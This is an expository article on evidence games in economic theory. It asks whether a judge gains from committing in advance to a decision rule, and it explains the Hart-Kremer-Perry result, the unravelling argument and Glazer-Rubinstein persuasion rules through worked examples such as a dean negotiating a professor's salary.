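# Whether a judge gains from committing in advance to a decision rule in evidence games

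## What is an evidence game, and what does it mean for a judge to commit?

An evidence game is a model from economic theory in which an informed party, the advocate, tries to influence an uninformed party, the judge, by choosing which verifiable evidence to show him. The advocate may withhold evidence, but he cannot show evidence he does not have. The judge sees what the advocate shows and makes a decision that matters to both of them. The advocate could be a lawyer in court, a manager disclosing results to the stock market, a seller demonstrating a product or a job applicant presenting references. A decision rule specifies the judge's decision for every body of evidence he might see, and the judge commits if he binds himself to such a rule before the advocate chooses what to show. A recurring question in the literature is whether the judge does better by committing.

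Evidence matters in these games because talk alone usually achieves nothing. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives the example of asking someone whether he deserves a pay rise, to which the answer is almost always yes. If saying certain words earned a higher salary, everybody would say them and they would stop carrying information. A document that only some people have can still carry information, because the others can't produce it.

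### Types and what they can prove

In the model, an advocate's type is everything he privately knows, including which evidence he holds. The judge does not know the advocate's type, but he knows how likely each type is and what each type could show, which is a fairly strong assumption.

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of the field by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), illustrates this with an advocate who either can or cannot play the piano. A pianist can play a sonata or bang on the keys, while the other type can only bang. Playing the sonata therefore proves that the advocate is a pianist. Banging proves nothing, since either type could do it, so an advocate who can't play has no way to prove that he can't.

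Formally, a piece of evidence is the set of types who could have produced it. The model requires evidence to be true, meaning that the set always includes the advocate's actual type. It also requires evidence to be consistent, meaning that every type in the set can present that same evidence. If a type could not present it, the evidence would rule that type out.

Much of the literature also assumes normality, meaning that an advocate can present all his evidence at once. Each type of advocate then has a most informative thing to show, which proves everything he could prove with any combination of his evidence. Normality can fail when time is limited. Suppose some musicians play only classical music, some only blues, some both and some neither, and an audition leaves time for one piece. A sonata proves only that the musician plays classical music or both, and a blues number proves only that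 he plays blues or both. A musician who plays both would need to play two pieces to prove it. If the audition were long enough for that, normality would hold.

Accounting and finance make heavy use of a simpler structure called Dye evidence, named after Ronald Dye's 1985 work. Some types of advocate can prove their type exactly and may show or withhold that proof, while others can prove nothing. Dye evidence satisfies normality because an exact proof leaves nothing to add.

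### Two orders of play

In an example from Hart and colleagues that has Dye evidence and can be solved by hand, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean. The professor wants the highest salary he can get. The dean wants the salary to match the professor's market value, and his loss is the square of the difference. The professor may have had recent news about a paper.

| Professor's type | Probability | Value | What he can show |
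|---|---|---|---|
| Paper accepted | 25% | 90 | The acceptance, or nothing |
| No news | 50% | 60 | Nothing |
| Paper rejected | 25% | 30 | The rejection, or nothing |

The dean is the judge, and the two parties can move in either of two orders.

Without commitment:

1. The professor learns his type and decides what to show.
2. The dean sees it and revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, that is, he works out how likely each type is given that it would have shown him this.
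3. The dean pays whatever salary is then best for him.

With commitment:

1. The dean announces three salaries, one for an acceptance, one for a rejection and one for silence.
2. The professor, knowing them, decides what to show.
3. The dean pays the announced salary, even if by now he would prefer to pay something else.

For the first order, we look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of plans, one for each party, such that neither party could do better by changing his own plan alone, and the judge's beliefs follow from the advocate's plan by Bayes' rule. Most of this literature also requires the judge to respond sensibly to evidence he did not expect to see. Without that requirement, the dean could, for example, plan to ignore all documents and pay everyone 60, the average value. No professor would then have a reason to show anything, so the dean would never actually have to ignore a document.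 But if a professor did show an acceptance, the dean would know for certain that the professor was worth 90 and would want to pay him 90. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) rejects such equilibria on the ground that a buyer acting in his own interest cannot resolve to ignore a relevant report.

That leaves one equilibrium outcome in the dean's game. The professor with an acceptance shows it and gets 90. The professor with a rejection hides it. Silence then comes from two types, those with no news and those with bad news, and the best salary for the dean to pay them is their average value:

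$$\frac{0.50 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 30}{0.75} = 50.$$

These two types are pooling, meaning that they show the same evidence (here, none), so the dean cannot tell them apart. The professor with no news gets 10 less than he would if the dean could tell them apart, and the one with the rejection gets 20 more. The dean's average squared error is 150.

A decision rule is ex post optimal, or credible, if the judge would want to follow it after seeing the evidence even if he were not committed to it. Paying 50 for silence is credible. Suppose instead that the dean had promised never to hold silence against anyone and to pay silent professors 60. Those with rejections would still keep quiet, and the dean would regret the promise when he faced a silent professor, because he knows that silent professors are worth 50 on average. His average squared error would rise to 225.

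### The value of commitment

The value of commitment is the judge's expected payoff from the best rule he can bind himself to, minus his expected payoff in the best equilibrium without commitment. The dean's generous promise shows that committing to a bad rule can hurt the judge, but the best rule never leaves him worse off than not committing. In the best equilibrium without commitment, the judge has a response to each possible body of evidence, and these responses together form a decision rule. If he binds himself to that rule, the advocate faces the same responses as before and still does best by showing the same evidence, so the judge gets the same payoff. The best rule must do at least as well.

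An advocate may be indifferent between two things he could show. The copied rule then guarantees the judge the old payoff only if the advocate keeps breaking the tie as he did in the equilibrium. The usual definition of commitment, which Ben-Porath and colleagues adopt, assumes that he breaks ties in the judge's favour, so the judge gets at least the old payoff.

So the value of commitment is zero or positive, and in most of economics one would expect it to be positive. Unlike an unbound judge, a bound judge can threaten penalties and promise rewards that he would later prefer not to deliver. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, describes this as typical of mechanism design, where the designer accepts a response that is inefficient after the fact because it gets people to tell the truth beforehand.

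An example from the same lectures shows how much a judge can gain from committing to a threat. There are 1,000 types, numbered 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001 and cannot prove anything. Every other type has probability 1/1001 and can prove its number exactly. The judge names a number and scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise, while the advocate wants the number to be high. A judge who has not committed will answer silence with 1,000, since type 1,000 was the most likely at the start and has no proof to show. Because silence gets the highest possible number, nobody proves anything, and the judge is right with probability 2/1001. If he instead commits to answering silence with 0, every type with proof shows it, and he is right with probability 999/1001.

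The threat works only because the judge is bound by it. Once all the others have come forward, he knows that a silent advocate must be type 1,000, but he still has to say 0. If he were free to correct his answer, he would, and the advocates would foresee this and all go back to saying nothing.

Promises can bring out evidence too. The dean could offer 55 for a rejection letter and only 50 for silence, and professors with rejections would then produce their letters. Once he saw a letter he would rather pay 30, so professors would believe the offer only if he could commit to it. But he gets this information by overpaying the professors he learns are worth less, which raises his average squared error from 150 to about 206. Hart and colleagues prove that in a broad class of evidence games, no rule the judge could commit to does better than the equilibrium without commitment. The 1,000-type example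 falls outside that class because under its scoring a small error counts as much as a large one.

### When silence gives everything away

The dean's difficulty is that half of the professors have no evidence, so a professor with bad evidence can withhold it and pass for one of them. The earliest results on evidence assume that everyone has evidence to show, and in that case the judge learns everything.

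Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data on his product and whose commission rises with the quantity he sells. He may report the data precisely, vaguely or not at all, but he cannot misreport them. Milgrom shows that in every equilibrium of the demanding kind described above, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer reads the salesman's report with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever it leaves out is as bad for the product as possible.

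The same logic applies to the dean if every professor, including those worth 60, can prove his value. The professor worth 90 shows his proof, because otherwise the dean would pay him as if he might be worth less. Anyone who stays silent must then be worth 60 or 30, so the professor worth 60 shows his proof for the same reason. The professor worth 30 gets 30 whether he shows his proof or not. Economists call this chain of disclosures unravelling.

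Milgrom's own proof is shorter. Whatever data the salesman has, he can disclose all of it, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who updates by Bayes' rule is right on average, so his estimate can never be too high either.

Commitment has no value in this benchmark, since the judge already learns all he needs and acts on it. This full revelation depends on the advocate gaining from every improvement in the judge's opinion. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out another equilibrium where the judge can only accept or reject, as with an employer who must pay a fixed wage. If the average applicant is worth hiring, the employer may hire everyone, and no applicant shows evidence because even the best would gain nothing by it. The fully revealing equilibrium still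 exists, so the value of commitment, which compares the best rule with the best equilibrium, remains zero.

Milgrom himself states a more serious limitation. His buyer can in effect verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect that the salesman is concealing something. A judge who can't do this doesn't know whether a silent advocate has bad evidence or none, and assuming the worst would be wrong about advocates who have none. Under Bayes' rule, he must therefore give silence some credit, and advocates with bad evidence then stay silent to get the same credit.

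With Dye evidence and a judge who minimises squared error, a single cutoff $v^*$ describes the result:

$$v^* = E[\,v \mid \text{the advocate has no evidence, or } v \le v^*\,].$$

Here $v$ is the value the judge is trying to estimate. He answers silence with $v^*$, advocates who can prove a higher value do so, and the rest stay silent. The equation requires $v^*$ to equal the average value of the advocates who stay silent in response to it. For any distribution of values, only one $v^*$ satisfies the equation. In the dean's case it is 50.

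The cutoff depends on how many professors have news. If 90% had news instead of half, still split evenly between acceptances and rejections, silence would be worth about 35 instead of 50, because most silent professors would be hiding a rejection. As the share with news approaches 100%, the salary for silence falls to 30 and the gain from hiding a rejection disappears. The old benchmark of full disclosure is the limiting case, in which everyone has news and so nobody has an innocent reason to be silent.

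### When the advocate is the one who commits

Commitment is also central to a related literature, but there the advocate commits rather than the judge. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) study an advocate who, before he learns anything, commits to a way of generating information and to reporting all of it. His influence comes from choosing in advance how much can be learned, whereas the advocate in an evidence game already knows his type and chooses what to reveal.

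In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, and the judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to be right as often as possible. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% if the investigation is perfectly informative. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of those flagged are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them, so the conviction rate rises to 60%.

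The judge in this story is fully rational and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. He reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if he had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor gains from the prosecutor's commitment.

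## Why does a judge facing one advocate often gain nothing from commitment?

In 2017, Hart and colleagues published a proof that in games like the dean's, no rule the judge can commit to does better than the equilibrium without commitment. The dean's average squared error in that equilibrium is 150, and a little algebra shows that no rule he could commit to would lower it.

### The dean's best rule

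The dean announces three salaries. Only a professor worth 90 can show an acceptance, so the dean pays 90 for it and makes no error. The dean still has to choose $x_-$, the salary for a rejection, and $x_0$, the salary for silence.

A professor with no news can only stay silent, so he gets $x_0$. A professor with a rejection can show the letter or stay silent, so he gets whichever of $x_-$ and $x_0$ is higher. So whatever the dean announces, the professor with a rejection, who is worth 30, gets at least as much as the professor with no news, who is worth 60.

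The dean would like it to be the other way round. If silence pays 30 or more, anything extra he offers for the letter moves the rejected professor's salary further from 30, so he should offer no more for the letter than for silence. Both types then get the same salary $x$, and the average squared error is

$$0.50\,(60-x)^2 + 0.25\,(30-x)^2 = 150 + 0.75\,(x-50)^2.$$

This is lowest at $x = 50$, which is what the dean pays for silence without commitment.

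He could also threaten professors who stay silent by committing to pay only 30 for either silence or a rejection. Professors with rejections then lose nothing by showing their letters. If they do, the dean learns every professor's type, but he must still pay 30 to professors with no news, who are half of the total and whom he now knows to be worth 60. His error triples to 450, and paying even less for silence would increase it further.

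| Salary for silence | Salary for a rejection | What rejected professors do | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 or less | Stay silent | 150 |
| 50 | 55 | Show the letter | 206 |
| 60 | 60 or less | Stay silent | 225 |
| 30 | 30 | Show the letter | 450 |

(All four rules pay 90 for an acceptance.)

### The same cutoff from both directions

The calculation extends to Dye evidence with any number of values. Suppose that with probability $q$ the advocate has no evidence and is worth $\mu$ on average, and that with probability $p_v$ he can prove that he is worth exactly $v$. If the judge commits to awarding $s$ for silence, the advocate can always get at least $s$ by staying silent. Given $s$, the judge therefore does best to award $v$ if the advocate proves a value $v$ above $s$, and $s$ otherwise.

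It remains to choose $s$. Raising it slightly brings the award closer to the value of some silent advocates and takes it further from the value of others. At the best $s$ these effects cancel:

$$q\,(s-\mu) + \sum_{v \le s} p_v\,(s-v) = 0.$$

Solving for the $s$ outside the sum's range gives

$$s = \frac{q\,\mu + \sum_{v \le s} p_v\,v}{q + \sum_{v \le s} p_v} = E[\,v \mid \text{no evidence, or } v \le s\,].$$

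This is the equation for the cutoff $v^*$ in the equilibrium without commitment. The unbound judge satisfies it because he gives silent advocates a reward equal to their average value. The bound judge satisfies it because that same average minimises his squared error, given that he can't reward the advocates with bad evidence any less. The left-hand side of the first equation rises with $s$, so it has only one solution.

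Suppose $s$ is again 50 for the dean, but the half of professors with evidence can now prove values spread evenly between 0 and 120, while those without are still worth 60 on average. The cutoff is then about 49.7, and roughly 41% of the professors with evidence withhold it. The dean would like to see this evidence, but any rule that got them to reveal it would do the dean at least as much harm as good.

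### Why bribes and threats don't help

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, explain the result by asking how a judge might use commitment to improve on an equilibrium. They consider a judge who allocates a good among several agents, but the argument can be made one agent at a time and fits the dean's case well.

Some types reveal themselves completely in equilibrium, such as the professor with an acceptance. The dean knows what this professor is worth and pays him that, so commitment can't improve the dean's decision about him.

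The remaining types pool, and the judge treats each of them as worth the pool's average. The professor with no news is worth more than that, so both he and the dean would like him to be separated from the pool, and the dean could then pay him 60 instead of 50. But the professor has no evidence that sets him apart, or he would already have shown it, and a promise the dean makes in advance can't give him any.

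The professor with a rejection is worth less than the average, and his rejection letter would set him apart. A dean who commits in advance could promise him a reward for showing it. But the dean wants to identify him in order to pay him less, and he will show the letter only if he gets at least as much as he would by staying silent, so the reward can't lower his pay. The dean could instead pay silent professors less, but that would take money from those with no news, who are already underpaid.

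The argument depends on the judge having only one incentive to offer the advocate, a higher award, which is exactly what the judge wants to withhold. When different types of advocate want different things, the judge can sometimes find an incentive worth offering.

Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that a judge in this position would not spend anything to acquire the power to commit, and that an economist modelling the situation need not settle whether the judge has that power, which is often unclear. They also conclude that anyone looking for the best rule to commit to can solve the game without commitment instead, which is sometimes much easier.

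### What the theorem assumes

Hart and colleagues allow for any finite number of types and for much richer evidence than Dye's model does. In their model, each type has a value to the judge and a set of pieces of evidence, and an advocate can pass for any type whose evidence is a subset of his own. The judge can't detect these deceptions. A professor who gave the dean only Referee 2's report would reveal that he was withholding something, so he would not pass for any type.

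Two conditions on the evidence follow from this set-up, and the proof uses nothing else about it:

- Every type can show all of its evidence.
- If type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

Normality, the assumption that an advocate can present all his evidence at once, delivers both.

A variant of the dean's problem adds a type that doesn't fit Dye evidence, professors who have had one paper accepted and another rejected. They make up 5% of professors and are worth 42, while those with only an acceptance make up 20% and are worth 102. The other two types are as before. A professor with both letters can pass for any of the four types, and he does best by showing only the acceptance. The dean pays 90 for an acceptance, the average value of the two types who show one, and 50 for silence. Hart and colleagues note that the dean's best committed rule gives the same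 outcome, so the result covers advocates who show a flattering part of their evidence as well as those who show none.

The model does not assume any connection between how much evidence a type has and how much the type is worth. If types with more evidence are always worth at least as much, every type reveals all its evidence, whether or not the judge commits. At the opposite extreme, suppose that drivers can show an insurer only speeding tickets, and that each additional ticket means a worse risk. Every driver can then pass for one with no tickets, so the insurer treats all drivers as average, with or without commitment. Most cases, including the dean's, fall between these extremes.

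The other assumptions concern what the two parties want. Every type of advocate prefers a higher award to a lower one. The judge's payoff must be single-peaked, which means that it rises as the award approaches some ideal level and falls once the award passes it. If $h_t(x)$ is the judge's payoff from giving the award $x$ to type $t$, this must hold for each $h_t$ and also for every weighted average

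$$h_q(x) = \sum_t q_t\,h_t(x),$$

where the weights $q_t$ are probabilities the judge might attach to the types. In other words, however uncertain he is about whom he is facing, there is one best award, and moving towards it always helps.

Squared error satisfies this condition. So do the payoffs of a judge who minds overpaying more than underpaying, or who cares more about getting some types right than others, provided that his losses grow at an increasing rate as the award moves away from the ideal. The requirement on averages can fail even when the payoff for each type has a single peak. In an example from Hart and colleagues, the judge's payoffs at five successive awards are 0, 3, 4, 7, 8 for one type and 8, 7, 4, 3, 0 for the other. If he thinks the types equally likely, his expected payoffs are 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, which have two peaks.

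The example with 1,000 types, where a threat did work, violates single-peakedness. The judge's absurdly low answer to silence adds only one mistake, about type 1,000, and the size of that mistake makes no difference to the judge's payoff. The dean, however, is worse off the more extreme his threat is.

### The theorem and its proof

A game can have several equilibria, so the theorem must specify which one it compares with the best committed rule. Hart and colleagues use the truth-leaning equilibrium, which they select by assuming that advocates have a vanishingly small preference for showing all their evidence and a vanishingly small chance of doing so whatever they prefer. As Jiang summarizes it in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020), an indifferent advocate discloses truthfully, and the judge takes unexpected evidence at face value.

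The truth-leaning outcome and the outcome of the best committed rule are each unique, and the theorem shows that they are the same. An outcome lists the award each type receives, so the advocate's award and the judge's payoff are the same in both cases for every type. This is a stronger result than equality of the judge's average payoff.

The proof considers each body of evidence that anyone shows in the truth-leaning equilibrium. This evidence is the whole truth for one type, and anyone else who shows it is a pretender hiding further evidence. In the dean's game, a professor with no news tells the whole truth by staying silent, while a professor who stays silent about a rejection is a pretender.

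If a pretender showed all his evidence, the judge would believe him and award him exactly what he is worth, so he pretends because the award for pretending is higher. That award is the ideal one for the group as a whole, which for squared error is the group's average value. Every pretender is therefore worth less than the average, so the truthful type must be worth at least the average.

Now suppose the judge commits to a rule that treats members of this group differently. Every pretender can copy the truthful type, so none of them can get a smaller award than the truthful type does. If the judge gives some pretenders a larger award to separate them from the group, the average value of those who remain rises, and the best award for them is at least the old average. The separated pretenders get even more, although each of them is worth less than the old average. The judge would have done better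 to give the whole group the average, as he does in equilibrium.

The judge's total payoff is a weighted sum of his payoffs from these groups. Since he can't improve on the equilibrium in any of them, he can't improve on it overall.

Hart and colleagues also show that a best committed rule must sort the types into groups and give each group its own ideal award. The groups must be ordered so that nobody can pass for a member of a better-paid group. With finitely many types, there are finitely many groupings to check, and for the dean just two qualify. He can pay everyone 60, with an error of 450, or pay 90 for an acceptance and 50 otherwise, with an error of 150.

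Even when commitment doesn't change the outcome, it can make that outcome easier to reach. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, three equally likely types are worth 0, 2 and 3. The type worth 0 can pass for either of the others, but they can't pass for anyone else. A judge who commits can award 5/3, the overall average, whatever evidence he sees. Without commitment, he reaches the same award in equilibrium only if the type worth 0 imitates the type worth 2 exactly one time in five and the type worth 3 the other four times. With any other odds, one kind of evidence would earn a higher award than the other, and the type worth 0 would switch to it.

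### Silence in court and in markets

Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, courts interpret the Fifth Amendment as forbidding a judge or jury to hold a defendant's silence against him. This rule is a commitment much like the dean's promise to pay 60 for silence. Under the theorem, a judge who commits to the best rule draws the same inferences from silence as a judge who makes no commitment, so Hart and colleagues conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences. They point to English law, where since 1994 suspects may harm their defence by failing to mention something they later rely on in court.

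The conclusion applies to criminal trials only as far as the model fits them. In the model, all evidence is true, showing it is free, and the judge cares only about fitting the award to the type. The right to silence also protects people from being pressed into false confessions, a benefit the model leaves out because it has no false evidence. The theorem does rule out a narrower defence of the right, which is that ignoring silence makes verdicts more accurate by changing what defendants choose to reveal.

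In finance, the judge is the market, which sets a firm's price after seeing what its managers disclose. Managers may legally withhold some information, and investors often can't tell when they do. The theorem implies that the market already separates good firms from bad ones as far as is worthwhile, and that contracts that commit to rewarding disclosure would not improve the outcome.

With squared error, this result for the judge does not lower the advocates' average award. In every equilibrium the expected award equals the expected value, which is 60 for the professors. Equilibria differ in how they distribute awards among the types, and the truth-leaning equilibrium does so most accurately.

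### Randomised awards

So far the judge has committed to a fixed award for each body of evidence. He might instead commit to a lottery, which in many economic problems separates types that a fixed payment can't. Hart and colleagues studied this in a 2016 companion paper, *Evidence Games with Randomized Rewards*, and had already worked out the main condition in the 2015 version of their original paper.

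The dean has no use for lotteries if professors care only about their average salary. His expected squared error from a random salary is

$$(\text{average salary} - \text{value})^2 + \text{variance of the salary}.$$

Replacing the lottery with its average leaves every professor's choice unchanged and removes the variance. The same reasoning applies to any judge with concave payoffs, meaning he always prefers the average of a gamble to the gamble itself.

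For other judges, Hart and colleagues require that all types of advocate rank lotteries in the same way, and that among the lotteries an advocate finds equally good, one is best for the judge whatever the advocate's type. Concave payoffs for the judge satisfy the second condition because the sure award is always best. Convex payoffs satisfy it because a gamble between the two most extreme awards is always best. The condition fails if the judge wants certainty for one type and a gamble for another. For example, if the judge's payoff from an award $x$ is $-x^2$ for one type and $x^2$ for the other, awards lie between −1 and 1, and the average award must be 0, the judge wants to give the first type exactly 0 and toss a coin between −1 and 1 for the second.

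A judge who can only accept or reject always meets the condition, because each chance of acceptance corresponds to exactly one lottery over the two decisions. Glazer and Rubinstein first compared the two orders of play for such a judge, in 2004 and 2006. They placed no restrictions on the evidence and found that some equilibrium always matches the best committed rule. In 2011, Sher extended their result to judges with more than two decisions and concave payoffs.

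### Which assumptions do the work

Hart and colleagues give a counterexample for every assumption in their theorem except a technical one about smoothness, but these counterexamples don't all matter equally for the value of commitment. If types want different things, or if the judge's payoff has more than one peak, there are games in which the judge does better by committing to his best rule than in any equilibrium without commitment.

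The counterexamples for the two conditions on evidence are milder. One is equivalent to an audition with time for only one piece. Suppose a musician who plays only blues is worth 0, one who plays only classical music is worth 2 and one who plays both is worth 4, all equally likely. The versatile musician can't show everything he can do, which violates the first condition. The best committed rule awards 3 for a classical piece and 0 for a blues piece, with an average squared error of 2/3. One equilibrium has exactly this outcome, with the versatile musician playing the classical piece. But in another he plays blues, both pieces earn 2 and the error is 8/3. Truth-leaning doesn't help choose between these equilibria, because it favours showing everything, which the versatile musician can't do.

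In this audition, the judge still does no better by committing than he does in the best equilibrium. But announcing the awards in advance guarantees him the better of the two outcomes.

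## Does the answer change when the judge can take in only part of the evidence?

Normality fails in the audition with time for only one piece, and many real decisions have a similar limit. An employer may have time to call only one of an applicant's former managers, and an investigator may be able to verify only one of the two procedures a doctor used. The proof by Hart and colleagues relies on normality, so it doesn't cover such cases.

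Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier result covers a judge who can take in only part of the evidence and can only accept or reject. Such a judge gains nothing from commitment, however little he can take in, but he may gain from being unpredictable about which evidence he will ask for.

### Checking one aspect of two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, model an advocate with two characteristics, or aspects, such as his performance in each of two previous jobs. Only the advocate knows them. The judge can freely check either aspect, but not both. Some advocates deserve acceptance and others don't, but all want it. The judge wants to make as few mistakes as possible.

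A rule in this model has three steps:

1. The advocate makes a claim about his two aspects, which may be false.
2. The judge either decides at once or checks one aspect, which he may choose at random. What he does can depend on the claim.
3. If he has checked an aspect, he accepts or rejects in the light of what he found.

The judge can punish a lie only by rejecting the advocate, so an undeserving advocate loses nothing by claiming to be deserving.

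In the paper's leading example, there are two independent aspects, each a number between 0 and 1 with all values equally likely. The advocate deserves acceptance if the two aspects add up to at least 1. A judge who ignores the claim can do no better than to check the first aspect and accept if it is at least 1/2. He is then wrong a quarter of the time.

He does better by letting the advocate choose which aspect to show and accepting if it reaches some threshold $z$. For thresholds of 1/2 or more, the probability of a mistake is

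$$(1-z)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2z-1)^2.$$

The first term is the probability of a wrong acceptance, where one aspect reaches $z$ but the other is too low for the sum to reach 1. The second is the probability of a wrong rejection, where both aspects fall short of $z$ although their sum is at least 1. Raising the threshold makes wrong acceptances less likely and wrong rejections more likely. The total probability of a mistake is lowest at $z = 2/3$, where it is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

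### A lower bound on mistakes

A more elaborate rule, perhaps with random checks, might conceivably do better than 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein rule this out with an inequality they call the L-principle. It concerns three types:

- a deserving type $(i, j)$, whose aspects are $i$ and $j$;
- an undeserving type $(i, s)$, with the same first aspect;
- an undeserving type $(t, j)$, with the same second aspect.

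On a grid of types these three are the corners of an L. If $\mu$ is the probability that the judge decides wrongly about a type, then under any rule

$$\mu_{ij} + \mu_{is} + \mu_{tj} \ge 1.$$

This is because the judge sees at most one aspect before he decides. Whenever he accepts the deserving type after checking the first aspect, he would also have accepted $(i, s)$ had that type made the same claim. Whenever he accepts after checking the second aspect, he would also have accepted $(t, j)$. So the deserving type's chance of acceptance, $1 - \mu_{ij}$, is at most the sum of the two undeserving types' chances.

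With the 2/3 threshold, the judge's mistakes fall in three triangles of the unit square, each with area 1/18. One triangle contains the deserving advocates whose aspects are both below 2/3. Lowering either aspect of such an advocate by 1/3 gives an undeserving type, and the two undeserving types complete an L with him. Any rule must therefore make mistakes on these L's with a total probability of at least 1/18. Glazer and Rubinstein construct similar L's around the other two triangles without overlap. Every rule therefore has an error of at least 3/18, or 1/6, and the 2/3 threshold is optimal because its error is exactly 1/6.

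### When the judge should toss a coin

In another of the paper's examples, police arrest a suspect based on the testimony of two witnesses, and his lawyer argues that the testimonies contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect if they do, but has time to investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness gives one of three accounts, numbered 1 to 3, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

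The judge learns nothing from a single testimony about whether the two agree. If he releases every suspect, he is wrong 1/3 of the time. The best rule without randomisation is to release the suspect if his lawyer can point to a witness who gave account 2 or 3. He is then wrong when both witnesses gave account 2 or both gave account 3, which has probability 2/9.

Random checking lowers this to 1/6. The lawyer states what both witnesses said. The judge then tosses a fair coin to decide which witness to investigate, and releases the suspect if that part of the claim is true. If the testimonies agree, the lawyer must misreport at least one of them, and the judge catches him at least half the time. The judge must toss the coin after hearing the claim, because a lawyer who knew which witness would be investigated would report that testimony truthfully and lie about the other.

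With two aspects and finitely many types, the judge never needs more than a fair coin to randomise. Glazer and Rubinstein show that for each claim of being deserving, he can assign one of three instructions to each side of the coin: reject, check the first aspect, or check the second. If both sides have the same instruction, he doesn't need to toss the coin.

They also show that the best rule never has an error above 1/3. If a share $\delta$ of advocates are deserving, rejecting everyone gives an error of $\delta$, while checking one aspect chosen by coin toss gives an error of at most $(1-\delta)/2$. The smaller of these is at most 1/3.

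The judge does not need the coin if the two aspects are uniformly distributed over the unit square, higher values always count in the advocate's favour, and the undeserving types form a convex set, so that any type midway between two undeserving types is also undeserving. The problem with the 2/3 threshold meets these conditions.

With three aspects, the judge may need to randomise even in a problem this orderly. Suppose each aspect is good or bad with equal probability, and an advocate deserves acceptance if at least two are good. The best rule without randomisation errs with probability 1/4. If the judge instead asks the advocate to name two good aspects and tosses a coin to choose which one to check, the probability of error falls to 3/16, because only advocates with exactly one good aspect can fool him, and they succeed half the time.

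### Would an unbound judge follow these rules?

So far the judge has bound himself to his rule. In a second paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) show that the 2/3 threshold is credible.

Suppose the advocate always shows his higher aspect. If he shows $t$, the judge can infer that the other aspect lies between 0 and $t$, with all values in that range equally likely. The advocate deserves acceptance if it is at least $1-t$, which for $t$ of at least 1/2 has probability

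$$\frac{t-(1-t)}{t} = 2 - \frac{1}{t}.$$

At $t = 2/3$ this is 1/2. The judge therefore wants to accept anyone who shows more than 2/3 and reject anyone who shows less, as the rule requires. The advocate has no reason to change his plan either, since his higher aspect passes whenever either aspect does.

An advocate who shows 0.6 has nothing better to show, so his other aspect is at most 0.6. The probability that it reaches the required 0.4, which would make him deserving, is 1/3. A judge who took the evidence at face value would treat the other aspect as independent of the one shown, put this probability at 0.6, and be more lenient.

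This is the equilibrium that suits the judge. *Selected Facts* (Antic and Chakraborty, 2022) studies a closely related game from the advocate's side. In the advocate's best equilibrium, he sometimes shows a fact that isn't his strongest, so the judge has to allow for the chance that the advocate is understating his case.

Rules that have the judge flip a coin are harder to make credible, because he must be willing to follow the coin whichever way it lands. In the two-witness case, lawyers can make him willing by varying their lies. Lawyers whose witnesses disagreed tell the truth. A lawyer whose witnesses gave the same account claims that one of them gave a different account, choosing each of the other two accounts half the time and always attributing the lower-numbered account to the first witness. For example, if both gave account 2, he claims half the time that they gave accounts 1 and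 2, in that order, and half the time that they gave 2 and 3.

When the judge now hears that the witnesses gave accounts 1 and 2, there is a 1/2 chance that this is true, a 1/4 chance that both gave account 1, and a 1/4 chance that both gave account 2. Checking either witness would expose one of the two possible lies. If the part of the claim he checks is true, the whole claim is true with probability 2/3, so he wants to release the suspect. He has no preference about which witness to check, so he is willing to let the coin decide.

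The 2004 paper proves that such an equilibrium exists for every problem with two aspects and finitely many types. The proof uses linear programming, which finds the best value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The judge's best rule minimises his mistakes subject to the inequalities from all the L's. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and the solution to the dual gives how often each undeserving type should tell each lie.

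The judge's indifference is a weakness of this result. He has no reason to prefer another method to tossing the coin, but no reason to keep the odds at exactly 50:50 either, and lawyers would exploit any bias they could predict. Glazer and Rubinstein don't treat credibility as crucial. A judge might keep to a rule for reasons outside the model, such as his reputation, and their equilibrium concept lets him believe almost anything after a claim he didn't expect.

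### When the advocate chooses what to show

The 2006 paper drops the opening claim and the judge's choice of what to check. Each type of advocate has a set of statements he could make, each of which proves something, and he makes exactly one. The judge then accepts or rejects. One statement may combine several facts, so the model covers an advocate who has time to present two documents out of five. The model places no restrictions on which types can make which statements.

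Suppose there are five facts, each equally likely to support the advocate or not. The advocate deserves acceptance if at least three support him, but he can present only two. If the judge accepts any two supporting facts as sufficient, she wrongly accepts him in the 10 cases out of 32 in which exactly two facts support him.

The best rule divides the facts into two groups, say facts 1, 2 and 3 in one and facts 4 and 5 in the other, and requires two supporting facts from the same group. Anyone with three supporting facts must have two in the same group, so the judge never rejects a deserving advocate. He accepts an undeserving one in only 4 cases out of 32. The groups have nothing to do with what the facts are about, but once advocates know the rule, the judge has good reason to reject someone who presents facts 1 and 4. If that advocate had a third supporting fact, he would have had two in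 the same group and shown those.

In *Persuasion and Limited Communication*, Sher (2008) finds that this arbitrariness is sometimes unavoidable. Under normality, at least one optimal rule treats equivalent pieces of evidence alike, but without it there are cases in which every optimal rule treats them differently. Sher also proves that finding the best rule in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

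### Why a random verdict doesn't help

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, if there are finitely many types, the judge never needs to randomise his verdict, for example by accepting a given statement 30% of the time. Some optimal rule accepts or rejects each statement with certainty.

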